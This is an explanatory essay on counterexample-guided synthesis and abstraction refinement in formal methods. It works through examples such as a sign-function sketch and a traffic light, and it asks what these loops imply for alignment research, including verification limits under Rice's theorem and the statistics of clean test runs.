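# Counterexample-guided refinement loops as a template for alignment research

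## What is a counterexample-guided loop?

A counterexample-guided loop is a method for finding something that must be correct in every one of a very large number of cases. A person or program proposes a candidate, and a checker searches for a case where it fails. If the checker finds one, that case guides the choice of the next candidate and the search starts again. If the checker establishes that no such case exists, the loop ends with that candidate as the result. The method comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to prove that programs and circuits meet a stated requirement. Its two best-known forms are counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which writes programs, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which checks existing systems using simplified models of them.

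Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of it follows a similar loop, in which a researcher describes a way to train a safe system, looks for a way the training could go wrong, and then changes the description. The resemblance is worth examining because computer scientists have proved things about the formal loops that nobody has proved about the informal one.

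### One candidate, all cases

The loop addresses problems of the form "there is a candidate x that is correct on every case y". In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y P(x, y), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and P(x, y) means "x is correct on y".

The "for all" makes the problem difficult, and it is easy to leave out by accident. In an example from University of Washington course notes (2026), a programmer wants a constant c such that c × n = n + n for every integer n. She gives the equation to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or reports that none exist. The solver returns c = 0 and n = 0. Those values satisfy the equation, but she asked only for some c and n that work together, when she wanted one c that works for every n. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) describes the intended problem as a game in which one player must fix the constant first,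 and an adversary who wants the program to fail then picks the input.

Solvers handle "is there a value such that" questions well but "for all values" questions badly. *CEGIS and Synthesis* (2026), a chapter from the textbook for Forge, a modelling language with a built-in solver, shows how quickly "for all" questions grow. Its example task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every node of a network. With five nodes there are 25 possible links, counting both directions and links from a node to itself, and so 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible sets of links. A tree is minimum only if no other tree among those 33 million sets has a lower total weight. A solver could in principle handle one formula with 33 million parts, but a few more nodes would make the formula too large.

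Checking a particular tree is much easier. Given the tree, the solver only has to look for a cheaper one, and "is there a cheaper tree?" contains no "for all". The same move works in general, because a fixed candidate x is correct on all cases exactly when there is no case on which x is incorrect. The loop therefore alternates between two questions that a solver can handle:

1. Given a finite list of cases Y, is there a candidate that is correct on everything in Y?
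2. Given that candidate, is there any case at all on which it is incorrect?

If the answer to question 2 is yes, the loop adds the case it found to Y and returns to question 1. If the answer is no, the candidate solves the original problem.

A counterexample-guided loop has four parts. The specification states what counts as correct, and it is formal if a machine can decide whether a given behaviour meets it. The candidate space is the set of everything the loop may propose. The checker, also called a verifier or an oracle in the formal literature, searches for a counterexample, which is a specific case where the candidate violates the specification. It reports either a counterexample or that it found none. The fourth part is a rule that uses the counterexamples found so far to choose the next candidate.

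That rule can take different forms. For the spanning tree, the solver can require the next tree to weigh less than the one that just failed, because weight measures how good a tree is. Programs seldom have such a measure, so CEGIS instead turns the failed case into a test that every later candidate must pass. A single round may achieve little this way. Forge gives the example of a program that should recognise even numbers and fails on 100. The next candidate has to handle 100, but it may fail on 101, and the one after that on 102. A more ambitious rule would be based on the cause of the failure. If the program failed because it contained a line that answers "not even" for everything above 50, the loop could exclude every program with that line, so one counterexample would remove a large class of candidates.

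In alignment research, the candidate is an alignment proposal, which is a method for training or using an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. One simple proposal is to have people rate the outcomes that a system predicts for its plans, train a model to predict those ratings, and let the system carry out the plans that the model rates highest. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes his work as alternating between thinking of such a method and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. A commenter on the post restated this in the notation of program synthesis, interpreting Christiano as using counterexamples to settle a statement that begins "exists alignment proposal: forall plausible worlds" and requires the proposal to be safe in each world. The commenter names CEGIS and CEGAR as examples of this technique from the field of programming languages,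 and finds them appealing because they turn a claim with two quantifiers (a "there is" and a "for all") into a series of questions with one quantifier each.

The comment describes the logical form accurately. Christiano's requirement is a "for all" statement, because he wants a proposal for which nobody can tell any plausible story of serious misalignment, and one that works only in the most likely circumstances would not satisfy him. The names of the loop's four parts also apply. The candidates are proposals, the specification is safety, the checker is a researcher who tries to construct a failure story, and the rule for the next candidate is the researcher's ingenuity in designing around the failure. Christiano is therefore asking the same kind of question as the synthesis researchers. But no machine can decide whether a described world is plausible or whether a proposal is safe in it.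 Whether his answers deserve the same confidence depends on what each part does in the formal loop, which a case small enough to count by hand can show.

### CEGIS on a program with five holes

CEGIS grew out of a style of programming called sketching, which Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) describe in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. The programmer writes the outline of a program, leaves holes in the parts that are tedious or hard to get right, and states separately what the finished program should do. The tool then searches for a way to fill the holes. The candidate space is the set of all ways to fill them, and the programmer controls its size by choosing what to leave open.

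The University of Washington notes use a sketch of the sign function, which should return −1 for every negative integer, 0 for zero and 1 for every positive integer. With letters for the holes, it looks like this:

```
sign(n):
    if n < A, return B
    otherwise, if n > C, return D
    otherwise, return E
```

Each of the five holes takes the value −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁵ = 243 candidates. The notes trace a run of CEGIS that ends in the third round. The last column below is an addition to that trace and gives the number of candidates that still pass every test, including the new counterexample.

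| Round | Tests so far | Candidate | Checker's report | Candidates that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 for every number | fails on 5, where the answer should be 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 for positive numbers, otherwise 0 | fails on −3, where the answer should be −1 | 27 |
| 3 | 5, −3 | −1 for negative numbers, 1 for positive, otherwise 0 | no failure exists | 27 |

The counts follow from the sketch. A is at most 1, so 5 is never smaller than A, and 5 is always larger than C. On input 5, the program therefore always reaches the second line and returns D. The test on 5 forces D = 1 but doesn't constrain the other four holes, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 candidates. Similarly, −3 is smaller than every possible A, so the program returns B, and the test on −3 forces B = −1. Only A, C and E are still open, which leaves 3³ = 27 candidates.

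All 27 programs pass both tests, but only the one with A = C = E = 0 is correct. The input 0 rules out A = 1, which would return −1, and C = −1, which would return 1. Zero then reaches the last line, so E must be 0. The input −1 must satisfy the first condition, which now requires A = 0, and the input 1 must satisfy the second, which now requires C = 0.

The two counterexamples in this run, 5 and −3, left 27 of the 243 programs consistent with both, so they were not enough to pin down the right function, as the notes conclude they were. The synthesizer could have proposed any of the 27 next, and in this run it proposed the correct one. If it had chosen A = 1 instead, the checker would have returned 0 as a third counterexample and the loop would have continued. The last call to the checker established that the program was correct, by searching all the integers for a failure and finding none.

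The inputs −1, 0 and 1 are enough to single out the correct program, because only one of the 243 candidates gives the right answer on all three. Two inputs could never be enough. When both thresholds are 0, the return values B, D and E separately determine the output for negative numbers, positive numbers and zero, so two inputs leave at least one of these values untested. The run in the notes never encountered −1, 0 or 1.

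Eliminating every candidate but one does not prove that the remaining candidate is correct, unless something else guarantees that the tests cover everything that matters. In the earlier problem of finding c with c × n = n + n, the single test n = 1 leaves only c = 2, which is correct. If the specification changes to c × n = n × n, the same test leaves only c = 1, which fails on n = 2. Adding n = 2 as a test leaves no constants, so CEGIS stops and reports that the sketch has no solution. The examples alone are enough to justify this report, because every candidate has failed at least one of them. According to the University of Washington notes, the usual response is to widen the sketch and try again.

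Solar-Lezama's own version of the algorithm differs from this run in small ways. It starts from one random input instead of an empty list. It represents the surviving candidates as a set of logical constraints instead of listing them, and each round adds constraints that rule out more candidates. It uses a SAT solver, which decides whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be true, both to pick a candidate that meets the constraints and to look for an input on which that candidate fails. Unlike the check in the sign example, his checker covers only inputs up to a chosen bound for programs on integers. The bound was 8 for most of the integer problems in his tests. The programs that passed were correct in general, but he could confirm this only by inspecting them by hand.

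### How many counterexamples does it take?

A computer could try all 243 candidates, so the case for CEGIS rests on problems with far too many candidates to try. Solar-Lezama's showpiece is AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data in fixed blocks. Each round substitutes bytes, moves them around and multiplies them by a matrix in an unusual arithmetic. Fast implementations combine these steps into lookup tables, and the programmer normally has to work out the algebra behind the table entries. In the sketch of an AES round, the programmer writes the lookups and leaves the tables blank. The tables hold 32,768 bits, so there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ ways to fill them, a number with almost ten thousand digits.

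The synthesizer found the contents, over 1,024 32-bit constants, after about 600 candidates. (Solar-Lezama gives 600 in his introduction and 655 rounds in his detailed account.) It spent 13 minutes proposing candidates and 66 minutes checking them, on a laptop that was modest for its time. The resulting cipher took 21.3 milliseconds to perform 50,000 encryptions. A hand-optimised version from OpenSSL took 19.7 milliseconds, and the specification, a plain transcription of the standard, took almost 20 seconds.

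To explain results like this, Solar-Lezama proposes the bounded observation hypothesis, which is that for a given sketch there is a small set of inputs E such that any candidate that is correct on all of E is correct on every input. For the sign function, E is −1, 0 and 1. He illustrates the idea with a procedure that removes an element from a doubly linked list, a chain in which every element points to both of its neighbours. Although there are innumerable possible lists, the procedure can go wrong in only a few ways. Code that can remove an element from the middle, the first element, the last element and the only element of a list will probably handle everything. The programmer doesn't have to write out these cases, because the checker can find a failure in any candidate that neglects one.

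Solar-Lezama presents the hypothesis as empirical. He counted the rounds that CEGIS needed on 30 sketches and found that the number rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. In his fit, which accounts for two thirds of the variation, fifteen doublings of the candidate space added about one round. Repeated runs on the same sketch gave similar counts, with a standard deviation above two rounds for only five of the 30. He infers that the number of observations needed depends more on something in the problem itself than on which candidates or counterexamples happen to come up.

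The sample behind these figures probably leans towards sketches that suit the method. Solar-Lezama chose problems for his timing tests that the synthesizer could solve in under fifteen minutes, and many of the same sketches appear in the count of rounds. Comparisons with solvers that tackle the "for all" directly are more informative, since both methods face the same problem. He ran two winners of the annual competition for such solvers on four of his sketches. One needed 94 seconds for the easiest sketch, which CEGIS finished in a tenth of a second, and solved none of the others. The second was about as fast as CEGIS on the two easier sketches but ran out of memory on the two harder ones. Forge reports a similar pattern from a single run of each method on a handful of tiny programs. For a program that forces a number into a given range, CEGIS took under half a second, while the direct query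 had not finished after a minute. Neither method managed within a minute to synthesize a program that counts the 1s in a binary number.

Solar-Lezama also says that some sketches can violate the hypothesis, and on those the loop may have to work through every possible input. This happened in one of his benchmarks, a sketch that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries all start blank. Each counterexample reveals only one entry, so the loop took as many rounds as there were inputs. The AES tables show a milder form of the problem. Each input helps to complete only a few entries, so the sketch took 655 rounds, while those in the solver comparison took between 4 and 15.

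The difference depends on how much one case reveals about the others. In the sign sketch, a single test on 5 settles the answer for every integer above 1, because all of those integers take the same path through the program. The cases fall into five groups (the integers above 1, those below −1, and −1, 0 and 1 each alone), so this loop needs at most six rounds, even though there are infinitely many integers. A blank table has no such groups. Solar-Lezama therefore does not expect CEGIS to beat general solvers on arbitrary formulas. He attributes its success on sketches to the fact that a sketch is a partial program in which someone has already written the structure of the solution.

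In the commenter's translation of Christiano's method to alignment, the bounded observation hypothesis would be the claim that a modest number of failure stories covers everything that could go wrong in any plausible world. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from problems where a programmer already knew the outline of the solution and only the details were missing. No one has such an outline for a safe AI system, so the success of CEGIS on ciphers and linked lists gives little reason to expect that a few failure stories would be enough.

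Solar-Lezama credits CEGAR, the older of the two loops, as an influence. He points out that the short list of inputs in CEGIS works as an abstraction, a small stand-in for the full set of inputs that is easier to reason about. The loop enlarges the list whenever it proves too crude. CEGAR applies the same idea to the system being examined, where the stand-in can fail in ways the real system does not.

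## How does CEGAR tell a real failure from a fault in the simplified model?

CEGAR checks whether an existing design, such as a circuit or a program, meets a requirement. It is a form of model checking, which represents a system as a set of states with transitions between them and searches those states for a violation. A state is one complete setting of the system's variables, and a run is a sequence of states in which each one can follow from the one before. If a run violates the requirement, the model checker returns it as a counterexample, which an engineer can follow step by step to see how the failure happens.

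The difficulty is the number of states. A system with n true-or-false variables has up to 2ⁿ of them, according to the chapter *Symbolic model checking* in the tutorial for the model checker SMV. A circuit with ten one-bit memory elements has only 1,024 states, which is easy to search. But a program with just three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶, or more than 10²⁸ (Tripakis 2019, *State explosion*). By 1991, better ways of encoding large sets of states had let researchers check some designs with more than 10¹²⁰ states. Even so, Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, calls this "state explosion" inevitable in the worst case in his talk *Model Checking*.

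The usual remedy is to check a simplified model with fewer states. Engineers used to build these models largely by hand, which took skill and did not settle what to do when a model failed the check. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) showed how a program could build the model and correct it. The journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), adds full proofs and more experiments.

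### Merging states

Their simplification is called existential abstraction. It sorts the real states into groups and treats each group as a single abstract state. Group A has a transition to group B if at least one state in A has a transition to at least one state in B. If h(s) is the group that contains the real state s, then

a → b in the abstract model exactly when there are real states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and s → t.

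An abstract state can do whatever any state in its group can do, and a run can start in a group if it can start in any of its members. The states in a group must agree on every basic condition that the requirement mentions. For example, if the requirement is about a light being red, a group cannot contain both red and yellow states, because whether the light is red would have no single answer for that group.

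With these rules, a proof about the abstract model is also a proof about the real system. Replacing each state in a real run with its group gives a run of the abstract model, because every real transition has, by definition, a matching transition between groups. The same conditions hold at each step of both runs. So if every abstract run meets the requirement, every real run does too.

The argument works only for requirements about all runs. The abstract model may satisfy "there is a run on which the light never turns red" when the real light does not, because an abstract run may not match any real one. For the same reason, when the check on the abstract model fails, the fault may be in the real system or only in the simplification, and further work is needed to find out which. Clarke and colleagues call a counterexample spurious if no real run matches it.

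### A traffic light with two states merged

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The requirement is that red always returns: at every point in every run, the light will eventually be red. The real light clearly meets it. Now merge green and yellow into one state called "go":

```
Real light:      red → green → yellow → red
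Abstract light:  red → go,   go → go,   go → red
```

The step from green to yellow has become a step from go to itself, so the abstract light can turn from red to go and stay there forever. The checker reports this run (red, go, go, go, …) as a counterexample.

The replay tests the run by following it on the real light. At each step, it records every real state the light could be in, given the steps so far.

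| Step | Abstract state | Possible real states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red |
| 2 | go | green |
| 3 | go | yellow |
| 4 | go | none |

From yellow the real light can only turn red, and red is not part of go. No real run matches the counterexample, so it is spurious.

The counterexample is infinitely long, but checking four steps is enough to decide whether it is real. The group "go" has only two members, so a real run that spent three steps in it would have to visit green or yellow twice. It could then repeat the part between the two visits forever, and the failure would be real. The journal paper proves that if the smallest group on an abstract loop has m members, replaying the loop m + 1 times is enough to decide whether a real loop matches it.

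The replay also shows where the model needs more detail. At step 3 the light must be yellow, which Clarke and colleagues call a dead-end state because it has no transition to another state in go. Green has such a transition, but the light cannot be green at step 3. They call green a bad state because its transition made the impossible step look possible. The remedy is to put green and yellow in separate groups. The checker then finds that red always returns, and this proof carries over to the real light, so the real light meets the requirement.

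In this small example, the split restores the original light, so the abstract model is no smaller than the original. A larger example in the paper has twelve states in four groups of three, and an abstract counterexample that passes through the groups in order. The replay reaches all of states 1 to 3, then all of states 4 to 6, but in the third group it reaches only state 9, which has no transition into the last group. State 7 has such a transition but is unreachable. State 8 is unreachable and has no such transition, so it can be grouped with either 7 or 9. Separating 7 from 9 removes the spurious counterexample and gives a model with five abstract states, compared with twelve states in the original.

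### The algorithm and the cost of a good split

The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. **Abstract.** Put two states in the same group if no condition in the program or the requirement tells them apart.
2. **Check.** If the abstract model meets the requirement, report that the real system does too, and stop.
3. **Replay.** If a real run matches the counterexample, report a real failure, and stop.
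4. **Refine.** Otherwise, split the group where the replay failed so that its dead-end states and bad states are separate, and return to step 2.

The simplified model can start with far fewer groups than the real system has states. In one example, the variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program's only conditions on them are x = y, x < y and y = 2. Pairs of values that make the same conditions true, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), share a group, so the nine possible pairs form five groups. If the real system is finite, refinement must eventually stop, because no group can be smaller than one state.

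Step 4 usually leaves a choice about how to split the group, and the best choice is the one that creates the fewest new groups. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from states like 8 in the example above, which are neither dead-end nor bad and so can go on either side. It also matters that the method splits the values of different variables separately, and so cannot move individual states around freely. The paper shows this with a group of nine states formed by two variables:

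| | First variable 3 | First variable 4 | First variable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second variable 7 | bad | either | either |
| Second variable 8 | dead-end | either | bad |
| Second variable 9 | either | dead-end | dead-end |

A split here means choosing which columns and which rows to keep together. Keeping columns 4 and 5 together and rows 7 and 9 together gives four groups, the fewest possible if no group is to contain both a dead-end and a bad state. Keeping columns 3 and 4 together and leaving the rest separate also works, but gives six groups.

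Their tool avoids the hard problem by treating every "either" state as bad. That leaves only one coarsest split, which a fast algorithm can find. For the table above, this shortcut produces six groups instead of four. The extra groups make the next check require more computation, but they cannot make its answer wrong, because the abstract model still includes everything the real system can do.

### How well did it work on real designs?

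The journal paper compares the tool with NuSMV, an established model checker, on four public designs and three industrial ones from Synopsys, a company that makes chip-design software. To strengthen NuSMV for the comparison, the researchers first added a standard reduction that removes variables that don't affect the requirement. The ratios below come from the paper's figures for running time and for memory used during the check itself.

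| Design | True-or-false variables | Times faster with CEGAR | Times less memory with CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| guidance | 55 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| waterpress | 21 | 1.6 | 39 |
| PCI bus | 89 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Industrial 1 | 72 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Industrial 2 | 101 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Industrial 3 | 190 | 41 | 6.5 |

The tool was faster on every design, and the gain was greatest on the largest one. Clarke and colleagues also claim an order-of-magnitude reduction in memory use during the check, but only one of the seven designs shows a reduction that large. The comparison also includes only designs that NuSMV could already handle.

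A multimedia processor from Fujitsu was a harder test. Both NuSMV, with the added reduction, and another leading model checker failed to verify it. The CEGAR tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and completed the verification after three refinements. It also found a previously unknown bug.

Engineers simplified the processor by hand before the tool started. The original description had about 61,500 lines of code. Because the aim was to check how data moved between parts of the chip, the engineers left out three operational units and then removed the circuitry that carries the data itself. This left about 10,600 lines, which the researchers translated into 9,500 lines for their tool, with about 500 latches (circuit elements that each store one bit). The theorem about abstract models covers only the simplifications that the tool made after that. The engineers chose their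 cuts by judgement, so a result about the 9,500 lines may not hold for the full processor if those cuts removed a behaviour that matters. The experiment shows that CEGAR can handle designs too large for other checkers, but here it only reduced the need for manual simplification.

### What changes after a counterexample?

Unlike CEGIS, which produces a new program after each counterexample, CEGAR leaves the system under examination unchanged. It revises the checker's simplified model of that system, and only when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. A real counterexample ends the loop, and an engineer then has to fix the design.

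CEGIS therefore searches for a candidate x that is correct on every case y, while CEGAR checks whether a given x fails on any case when there are too many to check directly. CEGIS also has to check for such a failure in every round, so a synthesis tool could use CEGAR as its checker.

CEGAR also corrects the cause of a failure, whereas a new test in basic CEGIS may correct only the case that failed. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the endless loop and every other run that depended on the same mistake, including one where the light stays on "go" for three steps and then turns red.

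The same method works when the aim is to find a run instead of ruling one out. In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and course slides from the University of Basel describe a version of CEGAR for this task. The program finds a plan in a coarse model and tries it on the real problem. If the plan doesn't work, the program refines the model to remove the flaw. If the coarse model has no plan, the real problem has none either, for the same reason that a proof about the abstract light also holds for the real one.

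### The simplified model must include every real behaviour

The guarantee allows the simplified model to contain impossible behaviour. The tool adds some by design, because working out the exact transitions between groups often takes too much computation. It can instead simplify parts of a system separately and then combine them, which may create extra transitions but never removes a real one. In Clarke and colleagues' example of a traffic light and a car, this shortcut produces a model in which the car can drive through a red light, although the real system never allows it. The tool then has another spurious counterexample to replay and remove.

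Leaving out real behaviour is much more serious. Suppose a traffic light has a fault that can make it stick on green, and the simplified model omits the fault. The model passes the check, so the loop stops and reports that red always returns. The replay cannot catch this because it tests only the failures that the checker reports, and here there are none. Passing the check therefore proves nothing about the behaviour the model leaves out. Such a model can still help find bugs, because any failure in it is a failure of the real system as long as the model adds nothing impossible.

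Existential abstraction avoids this problem because it derives the abstract transitions from a complete description of the system, so every transition in that description has a counterpart in the model. Someone who simplifies by hand, whether in a circuit diagram or in a thought experiment about a future AI system, doesn't have this guarantee. Before relying on a proof about the simplified model, they must show that the model includes everything the real system can do.

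## What does the loop guarantee when it stops, and when does it never stop?

Just as a CEGAR proof depends on a complete simplified model, a CEGIS result depends on the checker. The program the loop returns is correct if the checker's final report of no failure is correct. Whether the loop ever reaches such a report depends largely on how many candidates there are.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study both questions for a family of methods they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. In these methods, a learner chooses candidates without direct access to the specification, using an oracle's replies to its queries. In CEGIS, the learner can either request a positive example, which is a behaviour that the specification allows, or submit a candidate and request a counterexample.

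### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

The request for a counterexample has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the checker must return a counterexample whenever the candidate is incorrect, so "none" means the candidate is correct. In the weak version, any counterexample the checker returns is genuine, but "none" means only that it did not find one. Some tools have to use the weak version because no algorithm can fully verify their candidates. When their loop stops, the program it returns has no known failure but may still be incorrect.

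Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle is sound, meaning it answers every query correctly. They leave soundness informal because its exact meaning depends on the queries and does not affect their theorems. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) makes it exact with two conditions. "Progress" requires the checker to accept every correct candidate and to answer every incorrect one with a counterexample that excludes it. "Honesty" requires that no counterexample excludes a correct candidate.

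The sign-function sketch shows what goes wrong without each condition. Suppose the checker lacks progress because it skips −1, 0 and 1. All 27 programs that are right on 5 and −3 are also right on every integer it checks, so it would accept any of them, although 26 are wrong. Suppose instead that the checker lacks honesty and reports once, by mistake, that the input 0 should return 1. CEGIS tests every later candidate against this example, and the only correct program fails. Even if the checker's other answers are all right, the loop will end by reporting that the sketch has no solution.

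### Finite and infinite candidate spaces

CEGIS must stop if the checker is sound, the candidate space is finite, and each step of the loop finishes. The loop stores every counterexample as a test, which permanently excludes at least the candidate that failed on it. A sketch with 243 candidates can therefore produce at most 243 failures.

If there are infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever even though one of them is correct. Suppose the candidates are intervals of integers and the correct one contains every integer from 0 upwards. A learner starts with the interval from 0 to 0 and always proposes the shortest interval that fits the examples so far. The checker returns 1 as a missing integer, so the learner proposes 0 to 1. The checker then returns 2, and so on. Every counterexample is valid and rules out a candidate, but there is always a longer finite interval to try next.

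The loop can also run forever when no solution exists. Suppose the learner must find a constant c larger than every integer n. No such c exists, but for any finite list of integers some c is larger than all of them, so the learner can always propose a new candidate, which the checker then refutes with a new counterexample.

If the space contains a correct candidate, Löding and colleagues give two ways to find one in finite time. One is to always propose the simplest candidate that fits the examples so far. Any ranking by simplicity works if only finitely many candidates are at or below each rank. For intervals, they rank the interval of all integers lowest and the others by the largest absolute value of their finite endpoints. The interval from 0 upwards then has rank 0, and the learner proposes it in the third round at the latest.

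This works because a sound checker never excludes a correct candidate. The learner therefore never has to go above the rank of the lowest correct one, and each failure removes one of the finitely many candidates up to that rank. Löding and colleagues point out that preferring simple candidates does not by itself make the loop stop. The learner that kept lengthening its interval also consistently preferred short intervals, but infinitely many intervals ranked before the correct one.

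The other recipe is to propose the largest candidate that fits. For intervals, the learner first proposes the empty interval, so the checker must return an integer that belongs in the correct one. Suppose the correct interval is 3 to 10 and the checker returns 5. The learner then proposes all the integers, and the checker might return 20 as one that does not belong. The next proposal is all integers up to 19. If the checker then returns −4, the next is −3 to 19. From here on, every counterexample moves an endpoint closer to 5, and only finitely many integers lie between the endpoints, so the loop must stop.

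The recipe extends to any candidates with a well-quasi-order, an ordering in which every infinite sequence contains some candidate followed later by one at least as large. If the loop never stopped, it would eventually propose a candidate larger than an earlier one. The larger candidate also fits all the earlier examples, so the learner, which prefers larger candidates, should have chosen it at the time. Löding and colleagues knew of no existing tool that used this recipe. It relies on the information in the counterexamples, whereas the ranking recipe would work even if the checker answered only "correct" or "incorrect". Neither recipe gives a limit on the number of rounds in advance, because the limit depends on a correct candidate that nobody has found yet.

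### Do some counterexamples help more than others?

A checker that finds many failures has to report one of them, and some choices would plausibly let the loop solve more problems. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) give the example of a program that should return 1 for points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1, and 0 for all others. Suppose the first candidate returns 1 everywhere and the checker always reports the failure closest to the origin. The points (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) then mark the four sides of the square, whereas an arbitrary failure could be a million units away.

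Always receiving the smallest counterexample, rather than an arbitrary one, doesn't increase the range of problems a learner can eventually solve. Jha and Seshia number the possible behaviours in order of size and treat a program as the set of behaviours it allows. If the checker reports behaviour 50 as a mistake, the learner can test each smaller behaviour in the candidate program by submitting a program that allows only that one. The smallest behaviour the checker rejects is the smallest counterexample, and finding it takes at most 50 extra checks. The proof doesn't address speed, so small counterexamples may still save time.

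For infinite spaces, Jha and Seshia use a weak standard of success. A learner succeeds if, from some round on, it always proposes the correct program, even if nothing indicates that it has reached that round. Their checker looks only for behaviours that the candidate wrongly allows, so a program that allows too little passes the check, and only a later positive example can show that it is wrong.

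They also study a checker that reports a mistake only if it is smaller than some positive example already seen. This resembles the industrial practice of simulating a system only for as long as its known correct runs last. If the learner has unlimited memory, this checker is strictly weaker than an ordinary one. One of their examples, with one candidate added, shows why. Suppose the correct program allows either every number or only the numbers from 0 up to some limit. If there is a limit, every mistake is larger than every positive example, so the restricted checker never reports anything. Unless something signals that the positive examples have run out, no finite number of them can show whether a limit exists. An ordinary checker settles the question as soon as the learner proposes the set of all numbers. A checker with a fixed size bound, like Solar-Lezama's, also fails on this example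 whenever the limit is above the bound.

If the learner's memory is limited, each checker lets it solve some problems that it cannot solve with the other. A learner with unlimited memory could keep all its positive examples, but one that stores little more than its current candidate loses the earlier ones. The restricted checker lets it recover some of that information. The learner submits a behaviour that is certainly wrong, and the checker reports it only if a larger positive example has already appeared. By repeating this with larger behaviours, the learner can work out how large its past examples were. Jha and Seshia construct a family of problems in which the learner needs this information.

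### How many examples single out a candidate?

In a finite space the loop must stop, but it may take a long time. Jha and Seshia relate the number of rounds to the teaching dimension, a measure from machine learning theory. It is based on a teacher who knows the correct answer and picks the most informative examples. For each candidate c, it counts the fewest examples that c gets right and that every candidate with different behaviour gets wrong somewhere. The teaching dimension of a space C is the largest of these counts:

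TD(C) = the maximum, over all c in C, of the fewest examples that only c fits.

The correct sign function has a count of three, since −1, 0 and 1 together single it out and no two inputs do. The teaching dimension of the whole sketch is five, because a teacher needs five inputs to single out the program that always returns 0: −1, 0, 1, an integer below −1 and an integer above 1. For each of these five cases, some way of filling the holes gives a program that differs from the always-0 program only in that case. For example, A = −1, B = 0, C = −1, D = 0 and E = 1 gives a program that returns 1 on the input −1 and 0 on everything else.

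In the worst case, the teaching dimension is one less than the number of candidates. Suppose one program rejects all of 1,000 possible inputs, and each of its 1,000 rivals accepts exactly one of them. Tests on 999 inputs cannot rule out the last rival, so the teacher has to use all 1,000. Jha and Seshia prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard.

The teaching dimension has been presented as a lower bound on the number of examples that synthesis needs, but it holds only when the examples must identify the program by themselves. A run can end sooner if the learner happens to propose a correct program and the checker confirms it. The run in the University of Washington notes ended after two counterexamples, although identifying the sign function from examples alone takes three. The first candidate in that run always returned 0, so if the specification had required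 0 everywhere, the loop would have stopped with no counterexamples, even though identifying that program takes at least as many examples as any other in the sketch.

A lucky guess is safe only because the checker confirms it on every case that the examples do not cover. If the checker cannot confirm correctness, the examples alone have to rule out every incorrect candidate.

### Can a checker be sound for every program?

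For nearly any requirement on what programs do, no checker can give a correct answer about every program. This is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It covers every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI systems and explains the idea behind the proof. Suppose a verifier could decide, for any program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier's answer is "acceptable", the program produces an unacceptable output. If the answer is "unacceptable", it produces only acceptable ones. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

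The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a procedure can decide by counting its states. The theorem also does not rule out proving a particular program correct, as the checker did for the sign function.

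Engineers can also use only programs whose structure makes a proof possible. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. In one of their designs, a second program, the judge, checks each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The system then meets the requirement whatever the model outputs, provided the model always finishes running and the judge is correct. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

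Rice's theorem also does not apply to a network that always finishes and takes inputs of a fixed size, because a computer could in principle try every input. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, which at 300 bits is more than 10⁹⁰, too many to try. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews results on how hard it is to verify various kinds of system. He argues that these results limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use, but adds that they describe worst cases and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

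Finding failures is often easier than ruling them out. If a program finishes on every input and a machine can check each output, trying inputs one by one will eventually find any failure that exists. But if there are infinitely many inputs and none causes a failure, the search never ends. So the weak version of the counterexample query can be implemented for many programs where the strong version cannot.

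### What does a clean set of tests show?

A checker that cannot cover every case can test a sample. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently from the same mix it will face in use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

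After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that it is. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure per million uses would take three million clean tests.

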